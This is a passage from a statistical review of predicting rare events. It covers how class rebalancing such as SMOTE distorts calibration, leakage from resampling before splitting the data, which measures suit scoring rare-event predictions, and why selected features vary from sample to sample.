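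The broadest test on real data is by Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*. They retrained published and new models on ten clinical data sets covering 605,842 patients, with event fractions from 1.9% to 34.9%. The models included logistic regression, tree-based methods and neural networks. The researchers changed only the balance of the training data, to one event per non-event, and scored each model on untouched test data. The typical change in AUC was −0.002 for oversampling, −0.004 for undersampling and −0.01 for SMOTE. The undersampling change could be chance.

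The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome coded as 0 or 1, got worse by 0.029 to 0.080, which is a lot when events are rare. For undiagnosed diabetes, which 4% of 45,431 people had, undersampling left XGBoost's AUC at 0.83 but raised its Brier score from 0.027 to 0.184. Predicting a 4% risk for everyone would have given a score of about 0.04. In a data set of patients with chest pain, 11.1% of whom had blocked arteries, oversampling moved the calibration intercept of a logistic regression from 0.05 to −2.08, the same value the formula gives.

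In one of the ten data sets, rebalancing clearly improved the ranking. Undersampling raised a random forest's AUC for predicting low blood sugar in intensive care from 0.88 to 0.91, but worsened its Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118. The forest's calibration slope was 0.11 before rebalancing, so its predictions were already far too extreme. Rebalancing might have improved a better-tuned forest less.

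Andersen and colleagues tried only a one-to-one balance and did not test recalibration. Their comparison may also slightly understate the harm of rebalancing. The "original" model for cardiovascular death in people with prediabetes had a calibration intercept of −3.30, nearly the same as those of its rebalanced versions, which suggests that its training already included some form of weighting.

### Why SMOTE looks better in its own literature

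Intharah and colleagues compared the published results of 76 papers, 37 of which propose SMOTE-style methods for generating synthetic events. New methods beat SMOTE in 79.0% of the decided comparisons. In 68 of the 69 studies that introduced a method, the researchers concluded that their own was the best overall. The only study that found no advantage over simple baselines was also the only one with a preregistered protocol.

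In 35 of the 71 empirical studies, the researchers chose their method's settings, or the amount of resampling, based on results from the same data they then used to score it. They also tried more settings for their own methods than for the ones they compared them with. One team chose its method's settings from 294 combinations and SMOTE's from two. Only one of the 71 studies compared its method with class weights, and only three compared theirs with a moved threshold.

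Researchers who are not proposing their own method find smaller gains. Intharah and colleagues compared SMOTE with untouched data on 110 two-class data sets using six algorithms, and how often SMOTE won depended on the score. By the G-mean, the square root of the product of the share of events caught and the share of non-events cleared, SMOTE won in 83.5% of the pairings of data set and algorithm. The G-mean depends on the threshold, so it rewards any method that shifts predictions towards "yes". By AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, SMOTE won in 49.7% of the pairings.

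With random forests and gradient boosting, the family that includes XGBoost, a threshold tuned on the training data beat SMOTE even on G-mean, by about 0.04. SMOTE also lowered the AUC of TabPFN-3.5, a tabular foundation model, by a median of 0.017.

### Resampling before splitting the data

Analysts test a model on records left out of its training. Rebalancing the data before splitting it into training and test sets invalidates that test.

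Suppose 20 of 1,000 ships had accidents, and the ships' features are random numbers, so they cannot predict which ships those were. An analyst copies the accident records until there are 980, 49 of each, and only then splits the 1,960 records at random, with 80% for training and the rest for testing. The model gives each test record the label of the most similar training record.

Each accident record in the test set has 48 identical copies, and almost certainly some of them are in the training set. The most similar training record is therefore a copy, so the model correctly predicts "accident" for practically every accident in the test set.

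The training set holds about 784 ships without an accident and the 20 accident ships, so for a test ship without an accident, the nearest record is an accident about 2.5% of the time. Overall, the model is right in almost 99% of the tests, even though its features carry no information. If the analyst had split the 1,000 ships first and copied accidents only within the training set, the model would have caught about 2% of the accidents in the test set.

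SMOTE makes the same error harder to spot because the synthetic records are not exact copies. Each synthetic accident lies on a line between two real ones. If the data are split at random afterwards, a test record can lie between training records on the same line, or be one of the real accidents used to generate them. A flexible model can then classify the test record correctly from nearby training records without having learned anything about new ships.

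The test set also ends up half events, which inflates the model's precision, the share of its alarms that are right. Suppose a model catches 80% of events and correctly rules out 80% of non-events. In the balanced test set, 80% of its alarms are right, but only 7.5% are when events make up 2% of cases.

Splitting the data first and rebalancing only the training part keeps records created by rebalancing from leaking into the test set. In cross-validation, both steps need to be repeated in every round. Class weights create no records, so they cannot cause this leak.

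Intharah and colleagues checked how often researchers make the error of resampling the whole data set before splitting it. They read 110 studies in full, taken from a random sample of those that apply resampling to a practical problem. Researchers resampled before the split in 46 studies and resampled only the training data in 41. In the other 23, the order was unclear. After weighting for the number of studies in each period, Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of applications resample before the split (95% interval 25.6% to 48.4%). They also describe more than 20 studies of preterm birth whose near-perfect scores fell sharply when Vandewiele and colleagues (2021) split the data before oversampling.

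### Can recalibration repair the damage?

If the distortion is only a constant, subtracting the constant should remove it. In van den Goorbergh and colleagues' simulations, refitting the constant on the original training data brought the median calibration intercept to between −0.07 and 0.03, except in the scenario with separation. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* (Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues) derives a similar correction for random undersampling and oversampling. In the paper's simulations and in data from a large stroke trial, correcting the rebalanced models generally improved their calibration and did not change their AUC.

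Carriero and colleagues were more pessimistic, concluding that recalibration often fails to restore calibration. They refitted only the constant, but rebalancing had also distorted the slope. With 2% events, oversampling cut XGBoost's calibration slope from 0.84 to 0.25, which means that its predictions were much too spread out, and changing the constant cannot correct that. The two conclusions are compatible, and they differ mainly because the studies used different algorithms and their recalibration methods could correct different amounts.

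Even the exact formula can give unreliable forecasts with tree-based models. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*, predicted wildfires in a region of Alberta, with one record per day for each 10 by 10 kilometre square. Only 0.06% of the training records had a fire. They kept between 1% and 10% of the fire-free records, trained random forests, multiplied the predicted odds by the share they had kept, and added up the risks to forecast the number of fires from 2012 to 2016. The largest forecast was more than 40% above the smallest. The forecasts varied with the share of records kept and the number of features each tree could consider at a split, though neither should matter.

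Part of the reason is that the correction formula magnifies small differences near the top of the scale. In Phelps and colleagues' simulation that kept 3% of the non-events, the highest predictions from two forests were 0.952 and 0.984. The correction changed these to 0.373 and 0.649.

A more flexible repair learns the correction from data that the model has not used. Platt scaling fits a logistic regression to the model's outputs, with a constant and a slope, and isotonic regression fits any curve that never goes down. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tried both on five data sets with random forests and gradient boosting, and measured the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies. The gap was 0.052 for untouched data and 0.061 after SMOTE, and Platt scaling cut it to 0.021. The analytic formula did not help the SMOTE models, as expected, because SMOTE changes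 the mix of events.

However, the average AUC, which SMOTE had raised from 0.850 to 0.867, fell to 0.848 after Platt scaling, partly because the recalibration used 30% of the training data. Liu did not recalibrate the models trained on untouched data, so we can't tell from the experiment whether SMOTE contributed to the better calibration. Holding back some events for recalibration also hurts more when there are few of them than it would in a large data set. van den Goorbergh and colleagues conclude that rebalancing followed by recalibration is worth the effort only if rebalancing improves the ranking.

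### Where rebalancing still helps

Rebalancing can improve the ranking for methods that produce crude probabilities. For example, suppose a model averages the outcomes of the five most similar records. At an event fraction of 1%, nearly every average is zero, so ships with true risks of 0.5% and 5% usually tie, and no threshold can separate them. Balancing the classes raises those risks to 33% and 84% in the training data, so the two averages often differ. Averaging the 200 most similar records in the original data would also separate the ships, so the gain mostly makes up for a poor choice of method.

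Results on real data are consistent with this. Intharah and colleagues describe a benchmark by Kovács (2019) with 104 data sets, in which SMOTE raised the average AUC of a decision tree from 0.812 to 0.881 and that of a support vector machine from 0.857 to 0.900. Kovács did not include strong tree ensembles. Elor and Averbuch-Elor tested them in *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?* (2022) and found that balancing helped weak classifiers but not strong ones. The best predictions came from CatBoost, another gradient-boosting method, trained without balancing.

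Undersampling also saves computation. King and Zeng's advice on how many non-events to collect suggests keeping several per event rather than just one. After undersampling, a logistic regression needs only its constant corrected, but a forest needs its probabilities recalibrated with a function fitted to data that has the natural event fraction.

Rebalancing can also produce more positive predictions from software that fixes the threshold at 0.5 and doesn't output probabilities. If the software supports class weights, they do this with the least damage to calibration. In Liu's experiment, class weights widened the calibration gap from 0.052 to 0.058, while undersampling widened it to 0.186.

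Nearly all of this evidence concerns two classes. Intharah and colleagues reviewed 37 SMOTE-type methods, of which only 13 had been tested on three or more classes. They also cite a 2026 benchmark of more than 40 methods on 57 data sets, which found resampling more competitive with several classes than with two. The case against rebalancing is therefore weaker for Chen and colleagues, who applied SMOTE-Tomek, a relative of SMOTE, to three risk levels. Rebalancing still distorts the probabilities, however. Changing the frequency of each level by a different factor changes the odds between every pair of levels, so a ship's predicted chance of reaching the high level no longer matches how often such ships reach it.

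## How should predictions of rare events be scored?

Accuracy misled people long before machine learning existed. From March to May 1884, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast, usually twice a day, whether conditions in each of 18 American districts favoured a tornado. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results:

| Forecast | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
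| "Tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| "No tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months after he published, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

Finley's forecasts were still useful. A tornado followed 28% of his "tornado" forecasts and only 0.9% of the others, so the odds of a tornado were about 45 times as high after a "tornado" forecast as after the others. An Australian teaching page, CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, misreads this ratio as odds of 45 to 1 that a "tornado" forecast would be a hit, when those odds were 28 to 72. Accuracy doesn't reflect the forecasts' usefulness because it counts a missed tornado and a false alarm as equally bad. Finley made 95 errors, and someone who never forecast a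 tornado would have made 51.

Gilbert proposed dividing the hits by the number of occasions when a tornado was forecast or seen, which gives 28/123, or 0.23. But he saw that this ratio also depends on how rare the event is. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that were forecast (28/51) and subtracted the share of occasions without a tornado that had a false alarm (72/2,752), which gives 0.52. Peirce also wrote down a formula for the average profit per forecast, an idea that reappeared a century later as net benefit.

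### How many alarms are right?

Suppose a model flags 80% of the ships that will have a severe accident (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those that won't (its specificity). Suppose also that 0.4% of ships have such an accident, which is about the share of Chen and colleagues' ship records at the high level.

Among 100,000 ships, 400 will have an accident, and the model flags 320 of them. It also flags 9,960 (10%) of the other 99,600. Only 320 of its 10,280 alarms are correct, a precision of 3.1%. Medical researchers call precision the positive predictive value.

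The same calculation is shorter in odds:

$$\text{odds after an alarm} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{specificity}}$$

An alarm from this model multiplies the odds of the event by 8, which is the sensitivity (0.8) divided by the false positive rate (0.1). If the model predicted incidents of any kind, with an event fraction of 4.4%, 27% of its alarms would be right at the same sensitivity and specificity. With an event fraction of 0.4%, the specificity would have to be about 99.7% for half the alarms to be right.

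The model can still be useful with a precision of 3%. By inspecting the tenth of the fleet that the model flags, an authority would reach 80% of the ships headed for a severe accident.

### Two ways to score a ranking

The AUC compares events with non-events, so adding more non-events of the same kind leaves it unchanged. It can therefore be high even when most alarms are false, which is why some researchers consider it misleading for rare events. They recommend the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against sensitivity (also called recall) at each threshold, and they summarize it by the area under the curve.

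McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, work out how the two areas differ. Use the score $t$ of each event in turn as the threshold, and let $\text{FPR}(t)$ be the share of non-events that score higher. Averaging over the events gives

$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \text{E}[\text{FPR}(t)], \qquad \text{PR area} = 1 - (1-\tau)\,\text{E}\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(\text{score}>t)}\right]$$

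where $\tau$ is the event fraction. The AUC counts every false alarm equally. The precision-recall area divides by the share of units above the threshold, which is tiny near the top of the ranking, so false alarms there weigh most.

Two invented models, each ranking 1,000 ships of which four will have an accident, show the effect. I take the area as the average precision at the four accidents:

| Ranks of the four accident ships | AUC | Precision-recall area | Accidents in top 10 | Accidents in top 110 |
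|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 203 and 204 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 2 | 2 |
| 101, 102, 103 and 104 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0 | 4 |

An authority that can inspect ten ships should choose the model in the first row, while one that can inspect 110 should choose the other. The event is equally rare in both cases, so its rarity doesn't determine which measure is better. McDermott and colleagues use the same argument to dispute the widespread claim that the area under the precision-recall curve is generally better when classes are imbalanced. They searched more than 1.5 million papers with the help of a language model and found that researchers often make the claim without a citation or cite papers that don't argue it.

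A score that favours the top of the ranking can also put groups with fewer events at a disadvantage. In a simulation with two groups, whose event fractions were 5% and 1%, McDermott and colleagues repeatedly chose the changes to a ranking that most increased the area under the precision-recall curve. The ranking improved in the group with more events, and in one version of the experiment it got worse in the other group. On real data, the pattern was mixed where the groups had similar event fractions and clearer where the fractions differed a lot.

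The area under the precision-recall curve also depends on the share of events in the test data. *Temporal and Behaviour-Aware Multimodal Modelling for Hour-Ahead Hypoglycaemia Prediction During Ramadan Fasting* (2026) scored the same models on data with about 4% events and on a subset with equal numbers of events and non-events. On the balanced subset, sensitivity stayed stable, but the area rose markedly because non-events had been removed.

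Van Calster and colleagues defend the AUC as a measure of discrimination but add that no AUC value proves a model useful. *Revisiting performance metrics for prediction with rare outcomes* (Adhikari, Normand and colleagues, 2021) describes models of death after aortic valve replacement that had high accuracy and a moderate AUC but caught fewer than 7% of the deaths. The models wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the survivors, which suggests a very strict threshold, and a lower one would have caught more deaths. The AUC averages over all thresholds, so it doesn't measure how a model performs at the one in use.

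### Scoring probabilities and decisions

The Brier score, an average of squared errors, also tests calibration. If a ship's true risk is $p$ and the model predicts $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The first term on the right is unavoidable, and the second is zero only when the prediction equals the true risk. Any other prediction therefore has a worse expected score. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

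The Brier score has a weakness for rare events, because its expected penalty depends only on the absolute difference between the predicted and true risk. Predicting 0.4% for a ship with a true risk of 4% adds 0.0013 to the expected score, the same as predicting 40% when the true risk is 43.6%. The first mistake would matter far more to most users. Log loss, the negative log-likelihood per record, is also strictly proper and penalizes the first mistake about 21 times as heavily as the second.

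A Brier score is hard to interpret without its baseline. Predicting the event fraction $\tau$ for everyone scores $\tau(1-\tau)$, which is 0.25 when half the units have the event and 0.0099 when 1% do. (Van Calster and colleagues mistakenly print 0.09 for the second case.) A score of 0.01 is therefore excellent in the first case and slightly worse than the baseline in the second. The scaled Brier score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the score to the baseline, shows this difference. Misreadings of the Brier score are common enough in clinical research to have prompted a commentary, *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025).

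Net benefit asks whether acting on the model beats acting on everyone or on no one. Let $t$ be the risk at which a user would just choose to act. Then

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{hits}}{n} - \frac{\text{false alarms}}{n}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The factor $t/(1-t)$ is how bad a false alarm is relative to a missed event. If missing a tornado is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, Finley's net benefit is (28 − 72/20)/2,803, or 0.0087. This is equivalent to catching 8.7 tornadoes per 1,000 forecasts with no false alarms. Never warning scores 0, and always warning scores (51 − 2,752/20)/2,803, or −0.031.

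Finley's tornado forecasts beat both always warning and never warning if a missed tornado is between 2.6 and 117 times as bad as a false alarm. Accuracy treats the two errors as equally bad, so never warning scores best of the three on that measure.

All these measures except the AUC and net benefit give an uninformative forecast a different score when the event fraction changes. With the event fractions of Chen and colleagues' high level and of their any-event label, the baselines are:

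| Measure | Uninformative forecast | Score at 0.4% | Score at 4.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Always "no" | 0.996 | 0.956 |
| AUC | Random ranking | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Precision-recall area | Random ranking | 0.004 | 0.044 |
| Brier score | Event fraction for everyone | 0.004 | 0.042 |
| Net benefit | Never act | 0 | 0 |

The fixed baseline of net benefit doesn't make it comparable across events either, since its maximum is the event fraction.

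### What rarity does to the measures

Even a sound performance measure can be unreliable when it is calculated from few events. Minus, Coley and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events*, tested this with records of 3,081,420 mental health visits, one per patient, each with 149 features. A suicide attempt followed 0.92% of the visits. They drew features from the real records and generated artificial outcomes at event fractions of 0.46%, 0.92% and 1.84%. They trained logistic regression, ridge regression and random forests on 5,000 to 1,000,000 records, estimated each model's performance by cross-validation, and compared the estimate with performance on 1.6 million new records. They repeated each scenario 2,500 times.

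The AUC estimates had almost no bias once the training data held about 1,000 events, whatever the event fraction. That takes roughly 54,000 records when 1.84% of them are events and 218,000 when 0.46% are. The number of events mattered because the AUC is an average over the events, and when non-events are plentiful, the number of events determines how noisy that average is. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.054 with 20 events in the test data, 0.024 with 100 and 0.008 with 1,000.

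Precision varied with the event fraction much more than AUC did. With a million training records, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.863 at the lowest event fraction, 0.855 at the middle one and 0.847 at the highest. When the model flagged the riskiest 5% of visits, 5.1%, 9.1% and 15.6% of its alarms were correct at those same event fractions. With enough events, Minus and colleagues could estimate precision accurately too, but more data would not remove these differences because the true precision changes with the event fraction.

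The figure of 1,000 events is less general than the principle because Minus and colleagues did not vary how strongly the features predict the outcome. They note that fewer events might be enough with stronger features.

### Scores on different targets are not comparable

Changing the target often changes the event fraction, and accuracy, precision and Brier scores can't be compared when the event fraction differs. The AUC also changes with the target, so it can't be safely compared across targets either, even though its baseline stays at 0.5.

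An ordered outcome has a separate AUC at every cut-off. *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (Gneiting and Walz, 2019) includes a simulated feature that has a correlation of 0.5 with a normally distributed outcome. The feature's theoretical AUC is 0.73 if the event is being in the top half of the outcome, 0.76 for the top 16%, and 0.82 for the top 2.3%. The feature's relation to the outcome is the same throughout, but the AUC rises because the more extreme events differ more from the average non-event. An analyst could therefore report a gain of 0.09 just by moving the cut-off from the median to the top 2.3%.

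An improved score can easily mislead when a study has redefined its outcome. *Addressing Class Imbalance in Low Birth Weight Prediction* (Morales, Bru-Cordero and Martínez-López, 2026) used 10,185 records of babies born in Medellín, Colombia, between 2011 and 2021. The World Health Organization defines low birth weight as under 2,500 grams, and 8.1% of births in the city's registry met that definition. The study defined a new event, a weight below 2,240 grams, which covers the lightest quarter of the low-weight babies. It reports that this change raised the AUC from 0.624 at baseline to 0.726 and sensitivity from 0.218 to 0.632.

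One passage describes the baseline as a logistic regression on the original definition of low birth weight. That can't be right, because all 10,185 babies weighed less than 2,500 grams, so the original label would be "yes" for every one of them, leaving nothing to predict. Another passage states that all the comparisons used the new label, and the results confirm it. The baseline's sensitivity of 0.218, specificity of 0.967 and accuracy of 0.781 are consistent only if 24.8% of the babies had the event, which is the share below 2,240 grams. If 8.1% had the event, the accuracy would have been 0.906.

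The study therefore compared several models of the same new event, not two different targets. The jump in sensitivity is what class weights and SMOTE produce at a fixed threshold of 0.5, and lowering the threshold would have a similar effect. The gain in AUC probably comes from some other difference between the baseline and the other models, since weighting hardly changes how a logistic regression ranks cases. The best model's Brier score was 0.185, barely better than the 0.186 from predicting 24.8% for every baby.

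Even if the baseline had predicted low birth weight among all births, as the paper's summary of its findings suggests, the comparison would not show that the new label improves prediction. A midwife wants to know which pregnancies will end in a low-weight baby, and a model trained only on low-weight babies cannot learn what distinguishes them from other babies. Morales and colleagues stress that their threshold does not replace the official definition.

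The better balance came from discarding data, not from extra information. At a low-weight rate of 8.1%, 10,185 low-weight babies imply about 115,000 heavier ones. Leaving out the heavier babies and splitting the low-weight ones at 2,240 grams cut the number of events from 10,185 to 2,525. The smaller class, which determines how reliable the AUC is, therefore shrank by three quarters.

Lengthening the prediction period also changes the target. *Navigating extreme class imbalance in suicide risk prediction* reports that the area under the precision-recall curve improved when the models predicted deaths over a longer period. A longer period contains more deaths, which raises the area even if the ranking does not improve.

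### A fair test

To compare two training labels fairly, an analyst trains a model on each and scores both on how well they predict the same event, such as a ship having a severe incident in the following year. The analyst sets the test records aside before rebalancing anything and keeps all of a ship's records on the same side of the split, so that no model is tested on a ship in its training data.

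Both models then use the same features and algorithm, but one is trained on the severe-event label and the other on the graded risk level. The graded model's predicted probability of the high level is enough to calculate its AUC. For the Brier score or net benefit, the analyst may first have to recalibrate that probability on separate data, because Chen and colleagues' high level does not require a severe incident.

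If the user also cares about minor incidents, the analyst can repeat the comparison with any incident as the event. The graded model might do better in one comparison and worse in the other, so the analyst should decide beforehand which one counts.

Even a fair test needs enough events to give a precise result. A test set made up of a fifth of Chen and colleagues' records would contain about 107 at the high level, and an AUC of 0.75 to 0.85 estimated from so few has a standard error of 0.02 to 0.03. The difference between two models is usually less uncertain than that, because both are tested on the same ships, but the test could still miss a small advantage for either label.

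## Why do the selected features change from sample to sample?

Many studies of rare events try to identify important features as well as produce a score. Chen and colleagues looked for the key factors behind ship incidents, and they object to occurrence labels partly because of a concern about feature selection. The selected features often change from sample to sample, whatever label is used. When there are few events, whether a truly predictive feature gets selected depends largely on chance. Features that carry similar information can also replace one another in the selection.

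### How the methods choose

*On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms* (Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown, 2018) groups selection methods into filters, wrappers and embedded methods.

A filter scores features without fitting the model that will use them. A simple filter divides each feature's estimated coefficient by its standard error and keeps the feature if this test statistic is above 1.96 or below −1.96. It keeps a feature with no effect in 5% of samples.

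A wrapper fits the model on different sets of features and compares the results. With 29 candidates there are about 537 million possible sets, so wrappers usually search step by step, as stepwise regression does. Forward selection starts with no features and adds the most significant one at each step, while backward elimination starts with all of them and removes the least significant. Both stop when no further step passes a threshold.

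An embedded method chooses features while it fits the model. The lasso subtracts $\lambda\sum|\beta_j|$ from the log-likelihood. This penalty grows at the same rate however small a coefficient is, so a coefficient stays at exactly zero unless moving it would raise the log-likelihood by more than $\lambda$ per unit. Ridge regression uses a squared penalty, whose slope shrinks to zero as a coefficient does, so it shrinks coefficients without removing them. A random forest gives each feature an importance score, such as the drop in the forest's performance after shuffling that feature's values among the records. The analyst then keeps, say, the ten features with the highest scores.

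All these methods keep or drop a feature by applying a sharp cutoff to a noisy estimate. A feature with a test statistic of 1.97 is kept and one with 1.95 is dropped, although either statistic would typically move by about 1 in a new sample. The lasso's $\lambda$ and a rule that keeps the ten top-ranked features set equally sharp cutoffs.

Rarity causes an extra problem if the importance score measures the drop in accuracy. If 0.4% of cases are events and a forest always predicts "no", shuffling a feature doesn't change its accuracy, so every importance is zero. This is an example of the mechanism Chen and colleagues describe, in which selection overlooks features that matter for the small classes. Measuring the drop in AUC or log loss avoids it. The mechanism doesn't apply to a coefficient's test statistic under a yes-or-no label, because a feature that helps identify ships without incidents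 also helps identify ships with them.

### How often does a real feature survive?

In the invented fleets used to illustrate standard errors, old ships had 1.88 times the odds of an incident. Suppose that is the true odds ratio, so the coefficient is 0.63. With 20 events, its standard error is 0.47 and the expected test statistic is 1.33. The actual statistic varies around that value with a standard deviation of about 1, so the feature passes the 1.96 threshold in about 27% of samples. With 200 events, the expected statistic is 4.2, and the feature passes in about 99% of samples.

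Now suppose there are ten such features, independent of one another and equally strong:

| Events | Expected statistic | Chance that a feature passes | Features selected, of ten | Selected in both of two samples | Typical odds ratio when selected (truth 1.88) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.33 | 27% | 2.7 | 0.7 | 3.4 |
| 50 | 2.11 | 56% | 5.6 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 2.98 | 85% | 8.5 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
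| 200 | 4.22 | 99% | 9.9 | 9.8 | 1.9 |

With 20 events, two research teams with separate samples would select fewer than one feature in common on average, and almost half of such pairs would have none in common. This would happen even though neither team made a mistake and every feature in the table is real.

Candidate features with no effect make the lists worse. If 40 of them are added to the ten real features, two of the 40 are selected on average, however many events there are. With 20 events, a typical list has between four and five features, and about 43% of the entries have no effect.

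In the ship records, the any-event label has roughly ten times as many positives as the high level, the same ratio as between the last and first rows of the table. If a feature affects both outcomes equally and its expected statistic is 4.2 under the any-event label, that statistic would be about 1.3 at the high level. Two labels can therefore produce very different lists of features even when the same features drive minor and severe incidents. An analyst can check for this by randomly subsampling the any-event data down to 534 events, the number at the high level, and seeing how much the list changes.

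### Why the survivors look too strong

With 20 events, a coefficient has to reach 0.93 to pass the test, which is an estimated odds ratio of 2.5. The true odds ratio is 1.88, so an accurate estimate fails, and the feature is selected only when chance has made its estimate too large. The coefficients that pass are on average nearly twice the true one, which gives the odds ratio of 3.4 in the table. With 200 events, almost every estimate passes, and the exaggeration almost disappears.

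The usual standard errors and p-values don't account for the features having been selected using the same data. *A practical application of a simple bootstrapping method* compares automated selection with models that keep every candidate, and lists the consequences: noise features appear to be independent predictors, effects are overestimated, and standard errors and p-values are too small. A second study of a selected effect is therefore likely to find a weaker one. Inflated coefficients also push a model's calibration slope below 1. The lasso shrinks the coefficients it keeps, which offsets some of the inflation.

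### Features that stand in for one another

Suppose a ship's age affects its risk, and its engine's age has a correlation of 0.9 with the ship's age but no effect of its own. In a model with both features, the correlation multiplies the variance of each coefficient by $1/(1-0.9^2)$, or 5.3. An estimate of the effect of the ship's age from 200 events is then only as precise as one from 38 events in a model without the engine's age.

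A method that keeps only the stronger of the ship's age and the engine's age will sometimes keep the wrong one. If the expected statistic for the ship's age on its own is 1.33, the engine's age looks stronger in 38% of samples. This falls to 17% with ten times the events and close to zero with a hundred times. More events help here because the ship's age is the better predictor. When two features measure the same thing equally well, such as deficiency counts from two inspection bodies, and the list has room for only one, each is equally likely to be chosen at any sample size.

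Correlated features can also make the lasso select the wrong features *consistently*. Suppose an outcome rises by one unit for each unit of a ship's age and of its manager's neglect, which are independent and on a common scale. Inspection deficiencies rise by two thirds of a unit with each, plus a little noise, and have no effect of their own. Coefficients of 1 on age and neglect give a lasso penalty of $2\lambda$, while a coefficient of 1.5 on deficiencies gives almost the same prediction with a penalty of $1.5\lambda$. The lasso therefore gives some weight to deficiencies, however many ships are in the data.

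*Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) gives the general condition for the lasso to select the right features in linear regression. Roughly, suppose we predict an irrelevant feature from the relevant ones with a linear regression, then multiply each coefficient by the sign of that relevant feature's effect. The results must add up to a number between −1 and 1. Here they add up to 4/3. Even when the condition fails, the lasso's coefficients can approach the true ones as data accumulate, so its predictions can be nearly right while it selects the wrong features.

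Correlation is probably one reason why methods differ so much in how consistently they select features from health records, where many diagnosis codes describe the same illness. *A Comparative Study of Feature Selection Methods for EHR Diagnosis Codes* (2026) repeatedly selected 100 codes for predicting opioid use disorder from bootstrap samples. A bootstrap sample imitates a new data set by drawing as many records as the original data contains, at random and with replacement. The overlap between two lists is the number of codes on both divided by the number on at least one. Lists from the elastic net, which mixes the lasso and ridge penalties, had an average overlap of 0.69, or about 82 of the 100 codes in common. A method that the study calls recurrence enrichment reached 0.95, or about 97 codes.

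The lasso can select different features even when the data stay the same. In *Investigating the instability of variable selection in Lasso-penalized Cox proportional hazards models*, Dobies and Huscher (2026) studied people aged 70 or over in Berlin, using 20 candidate features chosen by medical experts. One outcome was death or a cardiovascular event, which 178 of 638 people had. They ran the same lasso 500 times, changing only how the records were randomly divided for the cross-validation that sets $\lambda$. The number of selected features ranged from 3 to 16. Even the feature with the largest typical coefficient, the level of a blood protein, was sometimes not selected.

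The predictions hardly changed. A model with three features had a C-index (a version of the AUC for the time until an event) of 0.685, and one with 16 features had 0.694. Raising the number of cross-validation folds from 3 to 15 reduced the standard deviation of the model's size from 5.3 to 3.7 features, but the lists of selected features still differed greatly. For deaths alone, with 218 events among 882 people, the lasso kept between 13 and 20 features, so it often removed almost nothing.

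### Heart attacks and breast cancer

*Automated variable selection methods for logistic regression produced unstable models* (Austin and Tu, 2004) is the best-known demonstration in clinical research. Austin and Tu used data on 4,911 patients admitted to hospital with a heart attack, with 29 candidate features for predicting death within 30 days. They drew 1,000 bootstrap samples and ran backward elimination on each, which gave 940 different models. Forward and stepwise selection gave similar results. Only three features appeared in every model, and more than half of the candidates appeared in fewer than half of the models.

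The figure of 940 overstates the instability, because two models that differ in a single feature count as different. Even if 14 of the features were stable and the other 15 each departed from their usual status (selected or not) in only 20% of samples, the most common model would appear in under 4% of samples. Bootstrap samples also exaggerate the role of noise features, since any chance pattern in the original data carries over into all of them. By the normal approximation, a useless feature passes the 1.96 test in about 17% of bootstrap samples, compared with 5% of fresh ones. The steadiness of the three features and the unsteadiness of the majority are better evidence about stability than the number of models.

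Genetic studies of cancer face a harder version of the problem because they have thousands of candidate genes and few patients. Two published lists of genes whose activity predicts breast-cancer survival contained 456 and 231 genes but shared only 17. In *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues tested whether differences in patients and laboratory methods explained the small overlap by using a single data set of 96 patients and 5,852 genes. They repeatedly selected 77 of the patients and each time listed the 70 genes that correlated most strongly with surviving five years without metastasis.

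Any two groups had at least 58 patients in common, yet their lists shared only 33.7 of the 70 genes on average. With bootstrap samples, which better imitate separate groups of patients, the overlap fell to 12.2 genes. The lists differed because about 1,200 genes correlated with survival, many of them almost equally strongly, and the noise in each correlation was larger than the differences between the correlations. Rarity was not the cause, since 45 of the 96 patients had a poor prognosis.

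Many other genes were just as useful. With the same 77 training patients as the original study, seven other sets of 70 genes, some ranked below 500th, predicted as well as the top 70.

In *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list*, Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006) used a mathematical model of how gene rankings fluctuate to estimate that two breast-cancer studies would each need several thousand patients for their lists to share half their genes. Jacobovic (2017), in *Are Thousands of Samples Really Needed to Generate Robust Gene-List*, objects that the model's assumptions conflict with other plausible ones, such as that only a few genes matter, and that the check on those assumptions misses severe violations. The estimate might therefore be too high.

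Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, tested part of the range by pooling eight data sets with 1,372 usable patients. Lists of 100 genes from random groups of 100 patients overlapped by 1.3% on average, and lists from groups of 600 by 16.6%. This agrees well with the model, which predicted a 20% overlap at 500 to 800 patients. The study did not test the model's prediction for a 50% overlap, and its overlap figure for groups of 600 is slightly inflated because two such groups drawn at random from 1,372 patients have about 262 patients in common.

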